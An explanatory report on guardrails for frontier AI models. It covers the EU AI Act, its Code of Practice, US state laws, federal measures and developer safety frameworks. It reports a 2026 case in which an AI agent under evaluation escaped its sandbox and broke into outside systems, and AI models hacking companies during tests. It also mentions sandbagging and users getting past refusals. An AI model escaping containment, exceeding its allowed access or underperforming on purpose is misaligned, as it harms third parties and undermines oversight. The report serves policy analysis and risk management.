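# Guardrails on frontier AI: the EU AI Act, US rules and the safeguards AI developers propose

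## What counts as a guardrail on frontier AI?

A guardrail on frontier AI is any measure meant to keep a frontier model from causing serious harm. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which at the end of 2026 means the newest models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the European Union, the AI Act, a 2024 regulation, places binding duties on the companies that make these models. The United States has no federal statute of this kind, but California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws. The White House relies on voluntary arrangements, and the companies have written their own safety policies.

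People use the word "guardrail" for very different things. Engineers usually mean software, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the word means legislation. The ideas before Congress include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch", and lawmakers have not settled on which to enact. A company may use the word for a public promise. These measures differ in what they act on and in what happens when someone ignores them.

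### Basic terms

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a company adjusts by running huge quantities of text, code and images through a training program. That company is the developer, or "provider" in the AI Act. Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that can do a wide range of tasks and that other firms can build into many products. The model behind a chatbot, for example, may also write software or drive an agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. The Act uses "systemic risk" for the large-scale harm that the most capable of these models could cause. US frontier laws use "catastrophic risk" and define it numerically.

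Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Lawmakers like to use it because a developer can calculate it in advance, whereas nobody knows what a model can do until someone tests it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would cover only developers training models above 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A machine performing a billion billion operations every second would need a little over three years to do that many. However, compute is only an indirect indicator of how dangerous a model is. Under the US executive order of June 2026, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered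 frontier models" based on a classified assessment of their cyber capabilities rather than on compute.

An external evaluation is a test of the model by people outside the company that made it. They might try, for example, to get it to write working attack code. An audit checks whether the company ran the tests that its own policy or the law requires, and whether its monitoring works. A company could pass an audit and still have a dangerous model if the rules it followed were weak. In practice, people often blur the distinction. The companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 agreed to work with an independent "auditor or evaluator" who would assess whether their controls work, which is closer to an audit. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the document neither establishes a common auditor nor specifies a testing method.

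Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. Engineers may use the model to write the company's code for months before any customer has access to it. Rules that take effect at release can miss both this use and testing. No court has yet decided whether the AI Act can apply to a model before release. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that some legal experts think the Act covers only models already on the market. A European Commission official read it more broadly, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing but that they become applicable if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market.

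### Three kinds of guardrail and one risk

Guardrails fall broadly into technical safeguards around a model, duties on its developer, and powers that outsiders hold over both. Each would deal differently with a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write the code to exploit them. Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order*, linked the June order to reports that frontier models can do both at scale.

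*Technical safeguards* apply to the model and the systems around it. In refusal training, the developer trains the model on examples until it declines certain types of request, such as a request for code to break into a hospital network. Misuse filters are separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers, and block exchanges that look like an attack. Users can find wordings that get past both. In cybersecurity, the skill that lets an attacker exploit a flaw also lets a defender find and repair it, so a model that refuses all such work is of little use to the people protecting the hospital. One answer is restricted access, where the developer gives the full capability to vetted security teams and a limited version to everyone else. All these safeguards depend on keeping the model's weights secure, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filters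 and retrain it until it stops refusing.

Refusals and filters mainly guard against malicious users. They do much less to stop a model working as an agent from going where it should not. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent under evaluation used two of the company's models to escape its sandbox, the closed computing environment in which a developer runs risky tests. It broke into several outside systems, including one belonging to Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. OpenAI had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards for the evaluation, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). There can be a good reason to leave safeguards off, since refusals hide how much a model can do, but doing so left the sandbox as the main barrier. In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests, after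 a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet.

*Duties on the developer* require the company to find out what its model can do, publish how it handles the danger, and report when things go wrong. For the model in the example, the developer would test its attack skills before release, have outside experts test them too, watch for misuse afterwards and report a break-in to the authorities. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, told journalists in Lisbon in November 2026 that the AI Act's obligations include outside testing, monitoring on the market and incident reports. The US state laws impose similar core duties. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists transparency plans, reports of critical incidents and, in Illinois, safety audits.

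Under a duty of this kind, developers can report only what they know. Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. But the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen also said that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

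*Powers held by outsiders* allow somebody other than the developer to inspect, intervene and punish. The AI Office used the mildest of these powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent developers of general-purpose models its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). After the summer's incidents, a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the Commission could also evaluate models, demand that developers reduce risks and, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In the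 example, the Commission could require the developer to strengthen its filters and, if that failed, take the model off the European market. A recall would not undo an earlier attack or retrieve copied weights.

Congress has given no federal agency a comparable power designed for frontier models. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The US government can still use laws that exist for other purposes. For example, the Trump administration placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and had lifted them by early July 2026.

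The three kinds depend on one another. A regulator cannot sensibly halt a model if the developer has told it nothing about that model, and a duty to reduce risk achieves little if no safeguard works. Some responses to the cyber risk are not guardrails on the model. The June order also directs agencies to form a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates their repair, which makes the targets harder to attack but does not change what the model can do.

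### How binding is a guardrail?

The same measure, outside testing for example, may appear in a statute or in a press release. Four degrees of bindingness matter here.

A *statute* binds developers whether or not they agree to it, and breaking it can lead to a penalty. This category includes the three state laws and the AI Act, which is formally a regulation but has the force of a statute in every member state.

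A *code that serves as evidence of compliance* is voluntary but attached to a statute. One example is the EU's Code of Practice of July 2025. A developer that signs and follows the Code can use it to show that it meets the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. A developer that does not sign has the same duties but must show the Commission by other means that it meets them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed.

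A *company's own policy* binds the company only as far as it chooses. The most important example is the safety framework, a written policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. A framework might set a capability threshold, such as a level of hacking skill above which only vetted users get full access to a model. The developer can rewrite its framework, but California's SB 53 obliges large frontier developers to publish one and comply with it. A developer that breaks its own rules can therefore also break state law, although it still decides much of what those rules contain.

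A *public pledge* has the weakest enforcement. In the one-page Accord, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord as voluntary, and the text goes no further than suggesting that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law. A signatory that ignores the Accord risks its reputation and perhaps the goodwill of the White House.

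A voluntary measure can demand more of a developer than a binding one, so this is not a ranking of how much each measure protects. The AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Those duties would not stop a cyberattack, whereas a safety framework that keeps a dangerous model from release would, for as long as the company follows it. The Act also sets heavier duties for models with systemic risk, which this comparison does not cover.

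Two of the American instruments fit the scale awkwardly. The June executive order requires federal agencies to design a framework for early government access to covered frontier models, but developers can choose whether to take part, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. The FRONTIER Act would be a statute if Congress passed it, but at present it binds nobody. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its introduction and referral to two House committees on 23 July 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, has since been rewriting it and may go ahead without the other, Jay Obernolte. If the current Congress does not pass the bill before it ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

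Much of the AI Act regulates uses of AI rather than the models themselves. Its requirements for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit scoring will apply from December 2027, and a ban on systems that produce non-consensual intimate images began on 2 December 2026 (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). The table includes only the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models and the other instruments that address frontier models directly.

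| Instrument | Author | Legal force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | European Parliament and Council of the EU | Binding EU regulation | Duties apply since August 2025; the Commission can impose fines since August 2026 |
| Code of Practice | Independent experts, with the AI Office as convener | Voluntary; signatories can use it to show compliance with the AI Act | In use since 2025 |
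| SB 53 | California legislature | State statute | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | New York legislature | State statute | Law, but takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 | Illinois legislature | State statute | Law |
| Executive order of June 2026 (EO 14409) | President Trump | Binds federal agencies; voluntary for developers | In effect |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | The White House and six companies | Public pledge without legal force | In place since 29 September 2026 |
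| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, with four co-sponsors | None unless Congress passes it | Bill in committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
| Company safety frameworks | Each developer | Company policy; California law requires large developers to publish and follow one | In use; developers can revise them |

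## Which models and developers do the rules cover?

The AI Act and the US frontier laws both use training compute to decide which models they cover, but they set different thresholds. The AI Act classifies models largely regardless of the developer's size. The US laws also classify models first, but most of their duties fall on developers with large revenues. The White House Accord covers only its signatories, and safety frameworks use capability thresholds instead of compute.

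| Instrument | Basic test | Test for heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | General-purpose model (indicative level: above 10^23 FLOP) | Systemic risk: presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Developer of a model above 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developer of a model above 10^26 FLOP | Over 36 months, "large": revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending; "very large": revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending |
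| Executive order of June 2026 | Classified assessment of the model's cyber capabilities | None |
| The Accord | Company's signature | None |
| Safety frameworks | The developer's own choice of models | Capability thresholds |

### The European tests

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51* page reproduces, sets no compute threshold. The Commission added one in its July 2025 guidelines, which SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025) summarises. A model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. The threshold is indicative, so a model that exceeds it but does only one narrow job should still fall outside the definition. Smaller, more efficient variants of a large model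 count as general-purpose if the large one does, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

The heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, and the European Commission's *Article 51* page sets out two ways a model can enter that class. The first is to have "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The second is designation by the Commission, which may decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Designation has no minimum compute. Its criteria are in Annex XIII of the Act and, as Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* page shows, include the number of parameters (roughly, the model's weights), the quality or size of the training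 data, the compute used and the model's reach. The annex presumes a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

A developer whose model meets the first test must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the test or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The developer can learn this long before training ends, because developers allocate compute in advance (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 112*). If the developer doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission may designate the model once it finds out.

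When it notifies the Commission, the developer can contest the presumption by arguing that, exceptionally, its model presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The argument has to rest on what the model can do, since the developer has already acknowledged that the model meets the compute threshold. The Commission can reject the argument.

Many companies fine-tune an existing model, meaning they train it further on their own data. The guidelines treat such a company as the provider of a new model only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* expects fine-tuning to exceed this threshold only in exceptional cases. A company that does exceed it has obligations only for the modification. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) adds that the one-third rule never applies to the original developer,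 whose later training of the model counts as part of the same model's lifecycle.

### The American tests

California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The statute, reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from AGORA, an archive of AI laws, counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and a program rewards good attempts, can add a great deal of compute after the first run. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model for which it intends to use enough compute to reach the threshold.

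All frontier developers in California must publish a short transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents and refrain from misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only "large" frontier developers, those with gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. Affiliates' revenues count towards this total, so a technology group cannot avoid this requirement by putting its AI laboratory into a small subsidiary.

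The first version of New York's RAISE Act defined a large developer by its spending on compute, with a threshold of $100 million in total, according to an analysis on JD Supra. It also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained on a larger model's output until they have similar abilities, if the compute cost more than $5 million. The legislature then repealed that text and adopted California's thresholds. The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* no longer mention distillation. Illinois's SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets the same compute and revenue thresholds, but large developers there do not need a framework until January 2028.

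The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would keep the compute threshold but change the financial test, basing its upper tiers on revenue and on AI development spending over the preceding 36 months. A laboratory that has $60 million in annual revenue and spends $2 billion on building models over three years would be a large developer under the bill, but its revenue is far too low for it to be one in California. A company with $600 million in annual revenue and less than $1 billion of AI spending over the three years would be large in California but not under the bill.

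The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that increase with a developer's size. All frontier developers would have to provide transparency and incident reports. Large developers would also need a safety framework with a yearly compliance audit. Very large developers would also have to retain a federally licensed outside body to continuously assess whether their safeguards are adequate.

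### A worked example

Engineers commonly estimate training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. The six stands for the operations that each parameter requires per token: about two when the model makes its prediction and about four when the training program works out how to correct it. (Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and then only that part counts.) For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

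6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The result is 360 times the indicative level for a general-purpose model and 3.6 times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. If the developer places the model on the EU market, it must meet the basic duties on documentation, copyright and training content. It must also notify the Commission and, unless it rebuts the presumption, meet the heavier duties on evaluating and reducing systemic risk. The developer could have calculated this before training began, so it should not wait until the model is finished to notify the Commission.

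In the United States, the same model reaches only 36% of the threshold. Neither the three state laws nor the FRONTIER Act would treat it as a frontier model, however rich its developer is. California only encourages frontier developers to report serious incidents involving models below the threshold. For US frontier duties to apply, the developer would have to train a model with the same number of parameters on about 42 trillion tokens, or add an equivalent amount of later training.

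### Is compute a good measure of danger?

A model's danger depends on what it can do, which training compute measures only indirectly. Better training methods and data let developers reach the same ability with less compute, and distillation lets them pass much of a large model's ability to a small one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, found that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was more capable. A compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

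A fixed compute threshold can also become too broad. Only a handful of models now exceed 10^26 FLOP, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Many of those models will no longer be at the frontier, but their developers will still have to file the reports.

Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this. LawAI, a legal research institute, calls them "an excellent initial filter" and recommends adding capability tests, exemptions and tiers of duties. A practical advantage of compute thresholds is that most companies can tell immediately, without any testing, that they are not covered.

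The AI Act has the strongest means of correcting the compute filter's mistakes. The Commission can designate a dangerous model below 10^25 FLOP, and the developer of a harmless model above it can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk. Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when technical progress requires it. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the Act "initially" sets the threshold at 10^25 and expects the set of covered models to change. These tools correct mistakes only as far as the Commission uses them. Before it can designate a model below the threshold, it must learn that the model exists and has unusual abilities, and the developer has no compute-based duty to notify it.

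The US laws provide far fewer ways to correct a bad threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature would have to enact them. The criteria listed on the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page favour simple definitions that outsiders can verify and developers can apply before training. Compute and revenue meet these criteria much better than capability does, so the review may well keep the basic approach.

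LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points to a common solution in regulation, where the legislature writes a general definition and an agency updates a more technical one. The FRONTIER Act would allow updates in only one direction, because the Commerce Department could raise the compute and money thresholds but not lower them. The department could therefore exempt models that have become ordinary, but it could not add a cheap model that turned out to be dangerous. The June executive order avoids this problem by assessing cyber capabilities directly, but the test is classified, so outsiders cannot check it.

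### Open weights, small firms, foreign developers and internal use

An *open-weight model* is a model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The AI Act exempts developers from some documentation duties if they release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information about it. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model in the example would therefore have the heavier EU duties even if it released the weights.

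The US state laws have no open-weight exemption. Their definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for modification or copying, as a release of weights does. The FRONTIER Act goes a little further and names such a release as an example of a "substantial modification" if the release calls for a new risk assessment. In that case, a developer that released the weights of an older closed model would have to publish a new transparency report.

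Neither system does much about people who modify an open model. In the example, the Commission's one-third rule would make a company a provider only if it used more than 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for further training. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the 10^26 threshold, which seems to exclude anyone who only fine-tunes another company's model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that companies which only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers in New York. Illinois's wording is less clear on this point. A small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, so the person who makes an open model more dangerous will often have no duties under these frontier rules.

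*Small firms* are not exempt from the EU's systemic-risk test, which has no revenue threshold. In the United States, the upper tier of every state law and of the FRONTIER Act does have one, so a laboratory with wealthy investors but no product falls outside it, however powerful its model. California's legislature knowingly accepted this to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but it acknowledged in its findings that their models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. New York also exempts its accredited universities when they do academic research.

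Whether the rules cover a foreign developer depends more on where its models are available than on where it is based. The AI Act's text at AGORA explicitly covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is established. New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state. Crowell & Moring read all three state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which in practice includes every major frontier developer. A state would find it harder to enforce its law against a company with no staff or assets there, especially one that had only published weights online.

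The US state laws clearly reach further than the AI Act on internal deployment. The AI Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* concludes that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. Lawyers and the Commission disagree about models still in testing. A company that kept its best model for its own engineers could argue that it had never placed the model on the market, even though the duty to notify can begin during training.

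The state laws define catastrophic risk to include risk from a developer's own use of a model. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they manage that risk, and must send the state a summary of their assessments of it, normally every three months. A developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available for use outside the company. A smaller frontier developer that keeps its model in-house does not have to send the summaries, but it must still report a critical safety incident. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power to suspend or restrict a model would also cover internal use and apply to frontier developers of any size.

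## What does the EU AI Act require of the most capable models?

The AI Act requires the developer of any general-purpose model to document it, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. If the model has systemic risk, the developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act states these additional duties in only a few lines, and most of the detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, which covers the process from the developer's first written policy to the reports it sends the AI Office after release.

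The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*), which postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring but left the rules for models unchanged.

### Duties on every general-purpose model

Article 53 first requires developers to keep up-to-date *technical documentation* describing how they trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, according to Springlex's *Article 53 Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Annex XI of the Act lists the minimum contents, including the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, the amount of training compute and the known or estimated energy consumption. Developers need not publish the documentation, but they must give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. The Code's Transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form for keeping this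 information in one place, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

The developer must also give *information to downstream companies*, meaning those that build its model into their own products. A company that makes a medical chatbot with someone else's model cannot see how the developer trained it or where it tends to fail. The information must therefore be enough for downstream companies to understand the model's abilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties, though the developer can still protect its trade secrets. A downstream company that suspects a developer of breaking the rules can now report it to the Commission through a dedicated channel, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

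Developers need a *copyright policy* because EU law generally allows companies to mine data from works they can lawfully access, unless the rightsholder has reserved that right. The policy must explain how the developer detects and respects these reservations. Companies that sign the Code's Copyright chapter promise, for example, that their crawlers will obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists the pages that automated programs may not visit. They also promise not to bypass paywalls.

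Finally, the developer must publish a *summary of the training content*. The summary follows a template that the Commission issued in July 2025 and lists the main datasets and the web domains from which the developer scraped the most material. A newspaper could learn from it that a developer had scraped its website, but not whether a particular article was in the training data.

The open-source exemption covers only the documentation duties, so developers who qualify still need the copyright policy and the public summary. Article 54 normally requires a developer based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, so that the AI Office has someone to contact.

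### The heavier duties of Article 55

For a model with systemic risk, the developer has four further duties. Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) page gives the wording for evaluation and risk reduction:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model cause harm;
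- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The Act defines systemic risk broadly (artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the definition alongside Article 55). The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, have a significant effect on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through the products built on a model. The effect can come from the model's reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

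Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, so a developer that intends to sell a model can't assess only what customers might do with it. But the article doesn't specify which dangers to test for, how hard testers should try to find them, or how much risk is acceptable.

### Following a model through the Code

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments, mostly in the order a developer would do the work.

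The 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, which exceeds the EU's systemic-risk threshold, shows what this involves. Suppose its developer has signed the Code and plans to sell the model in Europe as a chatbot and coding agent. The dates, thresholds and test results below are hypothetical.

#### Write a framework

Under the Code, the developer first writes a Safety and Security Framework. It explains how the developer will assess and reduce systemic risks, what level of risk it will accept, which safeguards each level requires and who is responsible. The developer must also estimate when its models will reach the next level of risk.

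The developer must have the framework ready within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has drafted such a document for an imaginary company. Its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the Code but also on California's SB 53, so a developer could plausibly use one framework in both the EU and California.

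The framework also sets trigger points for lighter tests during development. The developer in the example might run a short set of hacking tests each time it uses another fifth of its planned compute. If the tests showed a sudden improvement, it would have months to prepare stronger safeguards.

#### Identify the risks

Every signatory must assess four risks, whatever its model is for:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks*: the model makes it easier to carry out an attack with such weapons, makes an attack worse, or contributes to an accident.
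- *Loss of control*: people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- *Cyber offence*: the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for example against a power grid.
- *Harmful manipulation*: somebody uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

The developer must also search for other systemic risks that its model might pose. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission's description of the duties when enforcement began included threats to fundamental rights alongside the four risks. Under the Code, however, a developer must consider fundamental rights when it searches for further risks, but it can conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind.

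For each risk, the developer writes scenarios that describe how the harm could happen. In one cyber scenario, a criminal group asks the coding agent to find a flaw in software that many hospitals use and to write code that exploits it. The group then locks the hospitals' records for ransom. The developer uses the scenario to decide what to test, in this case whether the model can find and exploit a new flaw without an expert's help.

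#### Analyse them

The analysis combines general evidence, such as past incidents and expert interviews, with tests of the model itself. The developer uses both to estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. The estimate can be a number or a rating on a scale such as "low" to "very high".

Testers must try to bring out the model's full ability. An attacker will retry a failed request, connect the model to other software and look for ways around its refusals, so a test limited to a single polite request is a poor measure of the danger. Testers must also watch for signs that a model is deliberately performing badly (sandbagging).

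Suppose the developer prepares 40 programs with security flaws that do not appear in the training data. In an ordinary chat, the model exploits four of them. When its refusals are switched off and it has debugging tools and many attempts, it exploits 12. The developer has to base its analysis on the 12. The chapter also calls for independent external evaluators, with some exceptions.

#### Decide whether the risk is acceptable

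The developer compares the result with the risk tiers in its framework, which are the Code's equivalent of capability thresholds. Each tier must be measurable, and developers define it mainly by what a model can do. At least one tier must lie above the model's current level, so that the company decides in advance what to do when a model reaches it. The developer must also leave a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and safeguards can be weaker than expected.

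In the example, a model reaches the framework's tier for serious cyberattacks when it exploits 15 of the 40 programs. The safety margin is five, so the developer must treat the model as having reached the tier once it exploits ten. The model has exploited 12, so the developer cannot release it with ordinary safeguards.

Signatories promise not to continue developing, releasing or using a model unless they judge its systemic risks acceptable. If they judge the risks unacceptable, they must take appropriate measures, such as adding safeguards or restricting access, and repeat the assessment. These measures may include withdrawing a model already on sale.

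#### Apply safety and security measures

Under the chapter, developers choose their own safety measures, but the measures must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. The developer in the example trains the model to refuse requests for attack code, adds misuse filters and gives only vetted security teams access to the full capability. Skilled testers then attack the protected version at the developer's request. In two weeks they obtain working attack code for one of the 40 programs, and the developer judges the remaining risk acceptable.

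This judgment would not hold if the developer published the weights, because anyone could then remove the safeguards and restore the model's ability to exploit 12 programs. The Code doesn't ban open-weight models with systemic risk, but a developer that releases one has to justify the risk without relying on safeguards that users can remove.

Security measures protect the weights from theft. The developer must state which attackers it intends to keep out, and these must include at least its own staff and non-state outsiders such as criminals. The developer might limit how many employees can access the weights and monitor for attempts to copy them.

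The Code waives the security commitment for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. A thief would gain little from stealing such a model, but the waiver will cover more closed models as open-weight models improve.

#### Submit a model report

The developer sets out its case in a Safety and Security Model Report, which covers the model's intended behaviour, the test results, the safeguards and any external evaluators' findings. Most importantly, the developer must explain why it considers the risk acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. In the example, it would have to say that its case depends on the filters and on keeping the weights secure.

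The AI Office must have the report by the time the model goes on the market. A developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 business days longer if it sends an interim report first. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before release. If the example model goes on sale on 1 September 2027, officials may not see the full case for its safety until that day.

The public may see less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive details.

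#### Keep it current

After release, the developer monitors how the model behaves and how people use it. It must update the report whenever it has reason to think its case for release no longer holds. If a researcher finds a wording that reliably gets past the filters, the developer has to reassess the risk without waiting for the next scheduled update.

For a signatory's most capable models, an update is due at least every six months, which here means by 1 March 2028. Exceptions apply if, for example, nothing relevant has changed or the company is about to replace the model with a more capable one. The developer must also review the framework at least once a year and check whether its staff have followed it.

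The incidents of July 2026 are directly relevant to this part of the Code. A Commission official said they highlighted the importance of developers "putting in place the necessary monitoring activities", according to a Reuters report in Financial Express, *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. But the incidents happened during testing, so monitoring that starts at release would have missed them. For such incidents, the tests and security measures that apply during development matter more.

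### What signing the Code changes

The European Commission assigns the Code's Transparency and Copyright chapters to Article 53 and the Safety and Security chapter to Article 55. Signatories can use each chapter as evidence that they meet the duties in the matching article. The law firm AKD writes in *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* that signatories have less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that choose another route. The AI Office already knows the signatories' method, so it can concentrate on whether they follow it properly.

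However, signing the Code does not create a *presumption of conformity*, which would require the Commission to assume that a company complies unless there is evidence to the contrary. Under Article 55, as it appears on Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* page, only a European harmonised standard can do that, meaning a technical document that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Developers can rely on the Code until such a standard exists, but a signatory may still be breaking the Act if its framework is badly written or its tests are too easy.

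Recital 41 of the Omnibus explicitly describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect". The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act, which would have given the code general validity across the EU. The Commission now assesses whether a code adequately covers Articles 53 and 55 and publishes its conclusion. It had already found this Code adequate in August 2025.

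A developer that does not sign the Code must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the developer compares its measures with the Code's and explains the differences. The Commission also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information. If the developer in the example had not signed, it could have used a different report format and different risk categories, but it would still have had to persuade the Commission that its cyber tests and safeguards were good enough.

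Companies can sign individual chapters. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the documentation and copyright duties.

### When the rules apply

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Articles 53 and 55 begin to apply to newly released models |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the model duties |
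| 2 December 2026 | Bans begin on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
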